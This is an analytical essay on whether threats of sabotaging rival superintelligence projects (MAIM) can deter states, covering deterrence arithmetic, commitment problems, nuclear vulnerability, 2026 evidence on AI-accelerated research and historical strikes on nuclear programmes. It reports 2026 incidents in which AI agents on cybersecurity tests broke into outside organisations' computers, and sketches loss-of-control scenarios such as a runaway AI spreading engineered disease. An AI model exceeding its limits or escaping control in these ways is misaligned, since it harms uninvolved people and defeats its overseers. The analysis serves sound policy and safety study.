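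There is also a free-rider problem. If China and Russia both want an American project stopped, each would prefer the other to carry out the sabotage and suffer the retaliation. If China acted, Russia would benefit without incurring *c*. Reading C requires at least one of them to act, so it fails if each waits for the other. Adding hostile rivals may therefore improve deterrence less than one would expect.

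### If sabotage only delays the project

The rule assumes that successful sabotage removes the danger completely, which probably overstates what sabotage can do. MIRI argues that it would probably only slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference early and return to the last good version. Destroying the hardware is also difficult. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and operators who noticed such an attack on a datacentre could turn off the power before it spread. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay draws on, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress, only more slowly. These exercises are a small sample of people playing a game, so they are weak evidence.

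A delay benefits the hostile state only to the extent that it reduces the danger. If the state's sabotage succeeds but removes only a quarter of the total danger, the expected benefit falls from 20 to 5, well below the loss of 15. A successful attack would have to remove at least three quarters of the danger for the state to break even.

How much danger a delay removes depends on what happens during it. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay might therefore let China catch up and remove most of the danger of an American monopoly. But it would do little about the danger of loss of control, and might increase it if both sides then rushed. If the attack removed all of the monopoly danger but none of the danger of loss of control, its expected benefit would be 12, and the state would not attack.

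The same reasoning explains why someone might count stealing a trained model as sabotage. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that theft is a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

If each attack delays a rival's project by only a few months, the saboteur must keep attacking and risking retaliation. It might then consider one large attack instead. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a similar choice in ordinary military competition, where a state may prefer to fight if it expects to lose less by eliminating an enemy's threat than by maintaining enough forces to deter that enemy over the long term. Sabotage that only delays a project may therefore lead a government to give up or to do something much more violent.

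### What the builder must believe

Deterrence works only if the threat persuades the builder to hold back, so the saboteur's willingness to attack is not enough. The builder must expect to do better by holding back than by pursuing superintelligence under threat of sabotage. Holding back is also risky, because a rival might build it first.

Suppose the builder values its own monopoly at 100 and a rival's at −100. Under threat of sabotage, a bid for monopoly has a 20% chance of success and leaves a 5% chance that a rival gets there first. The builder also expects to lose 30 through wasted investment, fighting and possible loss of control, so the bid is worth 20 − 30 − 5 = −15. If the rival's chance stays at 5% when the builder holds back, restraint is worth −5, and the builder holds back. But if the builder thinks holding back would raise the rival's chance to 30%, restraint is worth −30,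 and it bids even though the threat of sabotage is the same.

MIRI's objection to MAIM is that the more a state fears a rival's monopoly, the more reason it has not only to sabotage the rival but also to build superintelligence itself. The fear that is supposed to make threats of sabotage credible therefore also makes them less effective as deterrents. MIRI grants that governments are often risk-averse, and that a strong chance of losing a huge investment might restrain them even if the expected gain seemed to justify the gamble. But it also thinks fear or ambition could lead them to take risks they would normally refuse.

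A saboteur therefore has to reassure the builder as well as threaten it. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. He adds that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If the United States could check that China was keeping to those limits, holding back would look much less dangerous to it.

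Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up to avoid sabotage or continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would at least slow a determined racer, but this partly misses the objection, since a state that keeps racing has not been deterred. Their plan to reserve the severest threats for methods such as an intelligence recursion gives a better answer. A state could then avoid sabotage with a much smaller sacrifice, giving up recursion but keeping the rest of its AI industry.

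The builder must also believe the threat, and a government cannot convince it simply by declaring a monopoly intolerable. Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia "would not be able to tolerate" Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but Germany's leaders largely discounted such warnings because Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Americans might likewise dismiss a real threat from Beijing.

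Fearon argues that, to be believed, a state has to do something that a less determined state would be unwilling to do. Mobilising an army can have this effect because it creates a real risk of war, which also makes it dangerous. Limited sabotage might work the same way for AI, with the same danger, and the escalation ladder partly relies on it.

### Why promises of benign use do not remove the motive

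A state building superintelligence might try to avoid sabotage by promising to use it peacefully. Fearon's account of the commitment problem explains why such a promise could fail even if the state meant it.

Fearon argues that because war harms both sides, two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to reach a settlement that reflects the likely outcome and spares both of them the fighting. He finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, as in July 1914. The other is that a state may be unable to commit itself to the settlement, because no higher authority can enforce it.

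His model of preventive war has a rising state and a declining one. In each period, the rising state demands a share of whatever they are disputing, and the declining state either accepts or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war is W₁ now and will increase to W₂ in the next period. The declining state's cost of fighting is K, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much both care about the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks now if

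δW₂ − W₁ > K(1 − δ)²

In words, it attacks if its power is about to fall too far relative to what a war would cost it.

For example, suppose control of everything in dispute is worth 1 a year and each government values next year at 90% of this year, so permanent control is worth 10. In a war today, each state would have a 50% chance of winning permanent control, and the declining state would lose 1 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 4 to the declining state, which is half of 10 minus 1. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will climb to 90% next year. It will then be able to demand everything, because the declining state would gain nothing by fighting. Even if the rising state gave up everything in dispute this year, accepting would be worth only 1 to the declining state, so it would attack. If the rising state's chance will climb only to 55%, accepting its best offer is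 worth 4.15 and peace is possible.

In Fearon's model, both states understand each other's motives and want to avoid war. The rising state would gladly promise to keep its later demands modest, but both know that it will have reason to ask for more once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. In his example, the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling much more of the Gulf's oil would have given it considerable bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

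A superintelligent AI could create an extreme version of this problem. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power drive several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive war. An intelligence recursion might cause a larger and faster shift than any in history. If AI progress were gradual, or if nuclear weapons still protected the weaker side, the shift would be smaller and a settlement easier to reach.

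In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. A country that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and military partners. A country with a decisive advantage over all others would have nothing to fear from them, so nobody could enforce its earlier promises. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain such an advantage. But he doesn't consider a rival's superintelligence unacceptable in itself. If the rival could guarantee that it would not trample other countries and would share the new wealth, he thinks accepting its superintelligence would be far more attractive than risking nuclear war.

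On Delaney's account, governments would find a monopoly intolerable because they lacked a guarantee, so a reliable guarantee could make it tolerable without anyone changing their values. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. European powers sometimes did this in the classical balance of power, when a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block the creation of any AI without this safeguard. China would need some way to check that the safeguard was real, and he thinks the United States may be reluctant to restrict itself so much.

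Greater openness would help only if what rivals learned reassured them. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. A government that saw a rival's AI project clearly might likewise find its worst fears justified.

Fearon is cautious about how often the commitment problem causes war by itself. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength before 1914, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the 1914 crisis that Russia would give way. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause war by itself. Sabotaging a datacentre would do the attacker less harm than fighting a continental war, so a weaker motive might be enough, though the harm could grow depending on how the victim responded.

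### Would American assurances comfort Russia?

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, but they offer no evidence from Russian officials or military doctrine, so the claim rests on its general plausibility. Fearon's argument gives it better support. Even if Russian leaders believed the American president was sincere, they would know that he could not bind his successors, or himself once he had the power.

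But this argument applies equally to Britain. The United States cannot guarantee its future conduct towards an ally any more than towards an enemy, yet few people expect Britain to attack American datacentres. The commitment problem explains why a promise does little to reduce the harm a state expects. The harm it expects before any promise depends on how far its interests conflict with those of the United States, and this is how friendly and hostile states differ in the decision rule.

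Even if Russia dismissed American promises, it could still doubt that the United States would want to crush it. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that would let the United States defeat any adversary from one that would let it do so while losing almost nothing. With only the first kind of advantage, the United States might decide that subduing a rival was not worth the lost trade, the diverted resources or the danger that a few surviving warheads would reach American cities. Russian leaders might find such calculations more reassuring than a treaty. But Delaney also notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as challenging its core interests, and Russian leaders would surely remember this.

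For MAIM to hold, any comfort Russia takes from an assurance must be too small to prevent an attack. If Russia has the hostile state's figures from the earlier example, it expects a harm of 100 from an American monopoly. If an assurance lowered this to 90, attacking would still gain Russia 18.8 and lose it 15. The assurance would have to lower the expected harm below about 58 to prevent an attack. Words alone would probably not achieve this, especially between governments that already distrust each other.

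Even if American promises did not reassure Russia's leaders at all, they would still have to believe that sabotage could succeed and that the American response would be bearable. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Its leaders would then have to judge an uncertain future under American dominance to be worse than an immediate war with a nuclear-armed United States, and they could distrust American promises without reaching that judgement.

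## Would a rival's superintelligence endanger other states' survival?

A rival's superintelligence could leave other countries poorer and weaker without ending their independence. It would threaten their survival only if its owner could disarm nuclear powers, or if it escaped control and harmed people in other countries. Strategists can judge the first danger using eighty years of nuclear history, but for the second they have mainly arguments, plus some accidents from 2026.

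### Could AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines, move launchers by road and keep several ways of delivering a warhead so that some weapons would survive a surprise attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that, besides exposing submarines and improving missile defences, superintelligence might locate mobile launchers on land or create deceptions elaborate enough to hide an attack until it was too late to respond. MIRI also gives the example of a cyberweapon that disables the arsenal.

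Fearon, who analysed the commitment problem, doubts that any of this would work against a prepared nuclear power. He explains why in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where he uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

Fearon starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The far larger American arsenal has not forced Kim Jong Un to stop building more. If superiority on that scale cannot overcome a small nuclear force, Fearon sees little reason to think that AI-driven economic growth would.

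To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. This would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Suppose the target has 100 separately hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9% chance for each weapon, that rises to about 90%, which still leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance that something survives to retaliate. A single breakthrough, such as a reliable way to see through seawater, would improve the odds against every submarine at once, but not against launchers on land.

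The attacker would also have to trust those percentages. A superintelligence could run better simulations than people can, but Fearon points out that nobody could check them against real attacks, so nobody could easily tell a good forecast from a misleading one.

The defender has easy ways to make the problem harder. Fearon cites Edward Geist, another RAND author, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed for such a strike may be too hard for any computer, and each decoy adds to the difficulty. If a commander chooses a route by flipping a coin in private, no intelligence could predict the route without information about the flip. If the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. A frightened state could also hide warheads on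 the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the attacker's own country.

Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can add decoys until the defender's sensors cannot keep up. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a warhead delivered by shipping container or underwater drone. Smugglers already move large amounts of drugs across borders, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

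Fearon argues that a nuclear power could use these countermeasures to keep its ability to retaliate, but he accepts that a race to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. Warheads in foreign cities or on the seabed would be easier to steal, lose or set off by mistake.

### The cyber route

A crippling cyberattack is probably the most serious of the proposed methods, because code needs no new factories, satellites or interceptors. Fearon replies that disabling a command network would disarm a country only until engineers restored it, so the attacker would have to launch physical strikes or overthrow the government before then. Damage to the weapons themselves could last longer. The main protection is air-gapping, or keeping computers physically disconnected from outside networks. Fearon expects that nuclear powers would do this more rigorously if AI made hacking easier, and he suggests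 protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper.

AI hacking has improved a good deal since he wrote. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the company's category for especially dangerous systems. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating means that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

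That is still far from disarming a nuclear power. The rating covers systems that an attacker can reach, and air-gapping is meant to put nuclear command out of reach. But air gaps can fail, as they did when Stuxnet reached control computers that were not connected to the internet. A government that relied on air-gapping would have to start checking its suppliers, maintenance staff and removable drives before it needed the protection, and keep checking them.

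Greater hacking ability could also make attackers more cautious. Fearon notes that if both sides had penetrated each other's systems, neither could be sure that its own complicated operations would go as planned. But he concedes that if only one state could remove every intruder from its own networks and disable its enemy's, it would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

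Fearon's one larger exception is an AI that could reliably control the minds of generals or leaders, which would defeat every precaution. His only answer is that nuclear weapons would then be among the smaller worries. He objects to arguing from such powers, because if people may imagine any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. He adds that racing to get such powers first would make no sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

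This is a fair complaint about the "unknown unknowns" that Hendrycks and colleagues list, but it does not show that unforeseen weapons are unlikely. They recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Twelve years later the United States used two atomic bombs. Fearon can show that the known routes to disarmament are very hard, but he admits the limits he puts on AI are loose.

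### What a working deterrent would not protect

Fearon's argument applies to a state that has prepared its forces, or has time to. Submarines take years to build, and even changing where a country keeps its warheads can take a long time. If AI improved very quickly, a small arsenal might be vulnerable before its owner could adapt it. Fearon says the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation, but he doesn't estimate it. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and would have less margin for error.

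AI could also make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, but not reliably so. Fearon doubts that a leader would plan an attack outside a crisis for this reason, since the possible gains would rarely justify the risk. He worries more about what happens during a crisis, because if each side thinks the other is tempted to strike first, each has a reason to attack sooner. States could face this danger even if none of them ever gained a strategic monopoly.

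Nuclear weapons are also much less useful for protecting interests a country could survive losing. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep its government in power, but few governments would risk it over export markets or a remote strip of land. A country with superintelligence might therefore take a great deal from a nuclear-armed rival without threatening anything the rival would risk nuclear war to protect. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance.

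Countries without nuclear weapons would be in a much worse position. Fearon expects AI to improve targeting and other battlefield technology, and he points to Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI would favour defenders once several countries had it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. A non-nuclear state facing a rival with the only superintelligence could not count on that advantage. It would depend on an ally's nuclear weapons or on the rival's restraint. Many of these countries already could not defeat the United States or China, so superintelligence would worsen an existing weakness. They would also be less able than a great power to sabotage the project.

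A rival might also use AI to threaten a government without invading. In another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND author Karl Mueller lists tools for manipulating foreign political systems among the capabilities that enthusiasts expect. Fearon finds it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted, and expects better propaganda to produce mostly distrust and division. But these could still bring down a fragile government, and leaders tend to treat threats to their own rule as threats to the state. Submarines and missiles would do little to stop such manipulation, although a nuclear power could threaten retaliation if it knew who was responsible.

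A state with superintelligence would still need time to turn designs into military power. Fearon notes that people have to build factories, produce weapons, train troops and settle thousands of disputes between organisations. He thinks the greatest military benefit might go to whichever country used AI to reform its defence industry, a task that depends at least as much on competent government as on capable AI. A superintelligence with many robots might shorten these delays but could not remove them, so the length of the state's lead over its rivals matters a great deal.

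### Can a lead of months become decisive?

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that a lead of a few months would be decisive, and they thought China could probably steal an American model anyway, since a trained model is a set of files. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same RAND collection as Fearon, expect the major powers to reach important milestones too close together for whichever is first to exploit its lead. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models have competed with Western ones despite American export controls. They add that the leading state would not know how large its advantage was or how long it would last, which would discourage it from doing anything dramatic.

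A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article answers that the gap in capability matters more than the gap in time. Suppose a country starts an intelligence recursion that makes its research ten times as fast, and its rival reaches the same starting point six months later. By then the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. Even if the rival speeds up as much, it remains five years behind in capability, though only six months behind in time. If the recursion had only doubled the speed of research, the capability gap would be one year's worth.

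The gap would close within months if progress levelled off, and it could close sooner if the rival stole the leader's model. Five years' worth of AI progress might produce excellent designs for submarine-hunting sensors, but the leader would still have only a six-month head start in building them. The recursion argument is therefore most worrying for weapons that consist mostly of software.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. These plans are a good reason for a government to watch the companies closely, but they are weaker evidence that a recursion would work, because companies often plan for things that never happen.

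### Is AI research starting to speed itself up?

By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and found no conclusive sign of a major obstacle in the coming year. It also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the essential stages of training without human help, which puts Anthropic in the period of AI-assisted research, before a recursion.

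Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the study. Anthropic commissioned it shortly before selling shares to the public, and the evidence METR considered most useful was redacted because competitors might learn from it. The redactions prevent outsiders from properly checking the estimate, though they do not make it wrong. They also count against Vaynman and Volpe's assumption that commercial incentives will keep breakthroughs fairly public.

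OpenAI's own figures also support this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The agents could handle 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models.

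People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. Researchers on later stages of training still credited only people. Some researchers complained that the agents lack research taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running. One colleague had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage for long.

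These figures come from companies measuring themselves, and they are hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merged each day implied that coding agents had at least doubled its researchers' output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusions about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample.

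Faster research is not the same as a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the difference in a simple model. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable AI with less computing power. They also affect how quickly researchers find the next improvement, both directly and by making the AIs that help with research more capable. Progress accelerates without any additional people or chips if

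a + b × c > 1

A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the rate of new improvements by *a* percent. It also raises AI capability by *c* percent, and each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of improvement by *b* percent. The total effect is *a* + *bc* percent. With invented values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.2 for *b* and 2 for *c*, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If *b* rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. A modest change in how useful AI is to researchers could therefore determine whether growth slows or speeds up.

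Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI performance, raised research productivity by 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point, so progress does not yet sustain itself, but the gain has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical research, found that some systems can improve how they make later improvements in limited settings, but that nobody has yet shown this process to accelerate reliably.

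The model also shows why full automation might not be enough. Even with no people involved, research slows down if the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AIs' ability to find them. Research could also run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs. A large supply of artificial researchers might therefore spend much of its time waiting for chips.

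Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from broad ones that are useful elsewhere. Companies might greatly accelerate narrow capabilities while accelerating broad ones less. Recursive self-improvement that produced systems brilliant at AI research might then help missile defence much less than the systems' results on AI benchmarks would suggest.

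The evidence from 2026 makes the recursion argument more plausible than it was when Hendrycks and Khoja replied to their critics in September 2025, but it does not establish that rivals could never close a lead of months. At the speed METR measured at Anthropic, a six-month lead would amount to slightly less than a year of progress at the old pace, and only if rivals had no similar speed-up.

### Would a loss of control reach other countries?

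A nuclear arsenal offers no protection against an AI that nobody controls, because it might have no cities or population to threaten. Fearon says he has no considered view on this danger, so his reassurance applies only to a state's monopoly on superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues think people could lose control gradually, by depending on AI until they could no longer switch it off. This would mainly harm the societies that let it happen, and sabotaging one project would hardly stop it. Someone might also deliberately release a dangerous system. A recursion is more relevant to MAIM, because a rival could try to interrupt it. They argue that if people started one at full speed with the best safeguards now available, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". Current safeguards are unreliable even for the first step. Researchers also could not learn by trial and error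 in the later stages, because one failed test might be catastrophic. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they do not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

In their simplest scenario, a runaway AI hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread engineered diseases. Fearon's doubts about complicated, untested plans reasonably apply to this one too. But an AI that did not fear retaliation could risk failures that a government could not, and releasing a pathogen requires fewer things to go right than destroying every hidden warhead. A disease would also spread to other countries, whether or not they had built any AI.

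Developers also take the risk seriously. Anthropic's own research is moving toward full AI self-improvement, but its *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this might make people more likely to lose control of the systems.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had broken into the computers of outside organisations. The incidents show that current agents can get past the limits their developers set and harm people who had no part in the work, and that a developer may find out only afterwards. Other governments now have a concrete reason to doubt assurances that a company will contain its systems. However, the agents seem to have been trying to do well on their tests, and the companies could still stop them. None of the incidents threatened a country's survival, and they provide little evidence about whether a far more capable AI would resist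 being switched off, or could keep itself running if it tried.

The risk a state will accept depends partly on what it stands to gain. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said the chance of igniting the atmosphere should be no higher than three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of disaster above 10% to avoid losing. A rival would bear the same risk without sharing the gains, so it could reasonably object to a probability the builder would accept. Of the two dangers, loss of control has less direct evidence, but it is the one a nuclear power has no established defence against.

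### When belief matters more than capability

Like Yudkowsky, Mueller thinks that a mistaken fear could lead a government to attack. He argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do, and how soon. If Chinese leaders became convinced that the United States was about to neutralise their nuclear weapons, they might strike first even if the American plan could never have worked. So even if Fearon is right about the technology, war could still break out if leaders disagreed with him.

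Mistaken beliefs could also prevent conflict. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and use an AGI built by a private company. Such doubts would make an American monopoly seem less threatening, though they should make Chinese leaders more worried about humans losing control of the AGI.

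Leaders will have to form these beliefs from poor information. Mueller points out that AI companies and their supporters want investment, which gives them strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, and that the American government has a relatively small voice. He advises the leading country not to oversell the technology's military potential if its rival is already nervous. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that faster, more open progress could be safer. The study of Anthropic shows how hard it would be to reassure a nervous rival. Its main finding was that progress had nearly doubled in speed, but the evidence that would have been most useful to a foreign intelligence analyst trying to learn why was blacked out.

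## Do states act as if a rival's decisive programme were intolerable?

No state has come close to a monopoly on superintelligence, so nobody knows how its rivals would respond. The closest evidence comes from the history of nuclear programmes. A government whose enemy was building a bomb had reason to fear for its survival, usually had years of warning, and often knew where the main facilities were. The comparison is imperfect. Most of these programmes belonged to countries that could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, so attacking them was much safer than attacking an American or Chinese datacentre would be. But a country's first few bombs would not have neutralised anyone else's deterrent, so its enemies also had less to fear than they would from a monopoly on superintelligence.

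### Who attacks nuclear programmes

The main statistical study of these attacks is Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). The political scientists collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered only if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised a strike that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

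Attacks on nuclear programmes have been uncommon, and very rare in peacetime. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks after 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in non-nuclear states, most of them during ongoing wars. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two in peacetime by then, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Peacetime attacks would still be uncommon if the count included the American cruise-missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which were presumably left out because both grew out of the 1991 Gulf War.

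A state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country building the bomb if the two had already fought, if that country was highly autocratic, or if their foreign-policy interests were very different. Past fighting makes sense as a factor because a government that has been at war with a neighbour can imagine how the neighbour would use a bomb in the next war. Israel never bombed Algeria's nuclear facilities, although Algeria may have wanted a weapon and was among the last Arab governments to consider normal relations with Israel. Fuhrmann thinks this is partly because the two had never fought a major war with each other. States hardly ever consider attacking an ally's facilities. He calls it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British facilities in the early 1950s to keep Britain from getting the bomb.

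The result on past fighting is statistically solid, but its size is uncertain. The estimated effect was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% range of about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with Fuhrmann and Kreps's own data and code and got the same figures. This confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether the original study categorised the historical cases correctly.

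Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and that worries about international condemnation did not seem to either. States would accept serious consequences if they saw a grave enough threat. This is the study's most encouraging result for supporters of MAIM, which requires a saboteur to risk retaliation from a great power. But the study covers plans that governments abandoned as well as attacks they made. If a government prepared a strike but gave up after considering the consequences, counting it with the governments that attacked would make retaliation look like less of a deterrent than it was.

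Fuhrmann's own accounts of individual cases support this. He says the United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that Indian officials gave up a strike on Pakistan partly because they feared condemnation. He acknowledges that many such considerations had no statistically significant effect. MAIM depends on whether a state attacks in the end, so the individual histories probably deserve more weight on this point than the statistical result.

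A more basic limit is that none of the targets in the data set had nuclear weapons. The finding about retaliation therefore covers only states that could hit back with aircraft, missiles or militias, and does not show how a government would weigh the risk of losing its cities to a nuclear strike.

If the pattern carried over to superintelligence, the United States would be more likely to attack than to be attacked. China and the United States fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is highly autocratic, so all three factors would favour an American attack on a Chinese project, while only the first two would favour a Chinese attack on an American one. However, Chinese leaders may not find American democracy reassuring, and they might see American hostility to one-party rule as a danger in itself.

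In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran's nuclear programme less likely than the press suggested, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an overt war with Iran. Both countries attacked in June 2025, after Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in April and October 2024. The case fits their explanation better than their forecast because, as in earlier cases, violence between the two states preceded the attack on the nuclear programme.

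### What the attacks achieved

The Allies tried several times to cut off the heavy water that German scientists wanted for a reactor. British commandos failed to destroy the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which delayed production by a few months. Germany then tried to move its heavy water out of Norway, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The Allies were already fighting an all-out war with Germany, so they could keep attacking without worrying that another raid might start one.

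Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the clearest case of a government acting as though a rival's programme were intolerable. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that if his government had waited, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France, which had supplied the reactor, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further.

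It is less clear how long this delayed Iraq. Iraq lost its most important facility, but Saddam then put far more effort into getting a weapon and hid the work better. When the Gulf War interrupted that effort ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. In 1991 the United States and its allies did not attack some Iraqi facilities because they did not know the sites existed or where they were. A state might similarly hide its AI research after a maiming attack.

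Osirak also suggests that inspections may not reassure rivals. The reactor was officially civilian and was inspected by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The inspections should have made it hard for Iraq to use the reactor for weapons, but Israel did not trust them to stop Saddam, and Iraq's hostile statements gave it little reason to. Fuhrmann argues that rivals with a history of conflict tend to assume the worst about each other's activities even when these are open to inspection. Governments that inspected each other's datacentres could remain just as suspicious.

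In 2007, Israel and the United States made different decisions about the same Syrian reactor. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he declined because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel then destroyed the reactor itself. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States. Syria could not stop the attack, and few governments condemned it. As MAIM assumes, one determined enemy was enough, but Israel ran a much smaller risk than a state attacking a nuclear power would.

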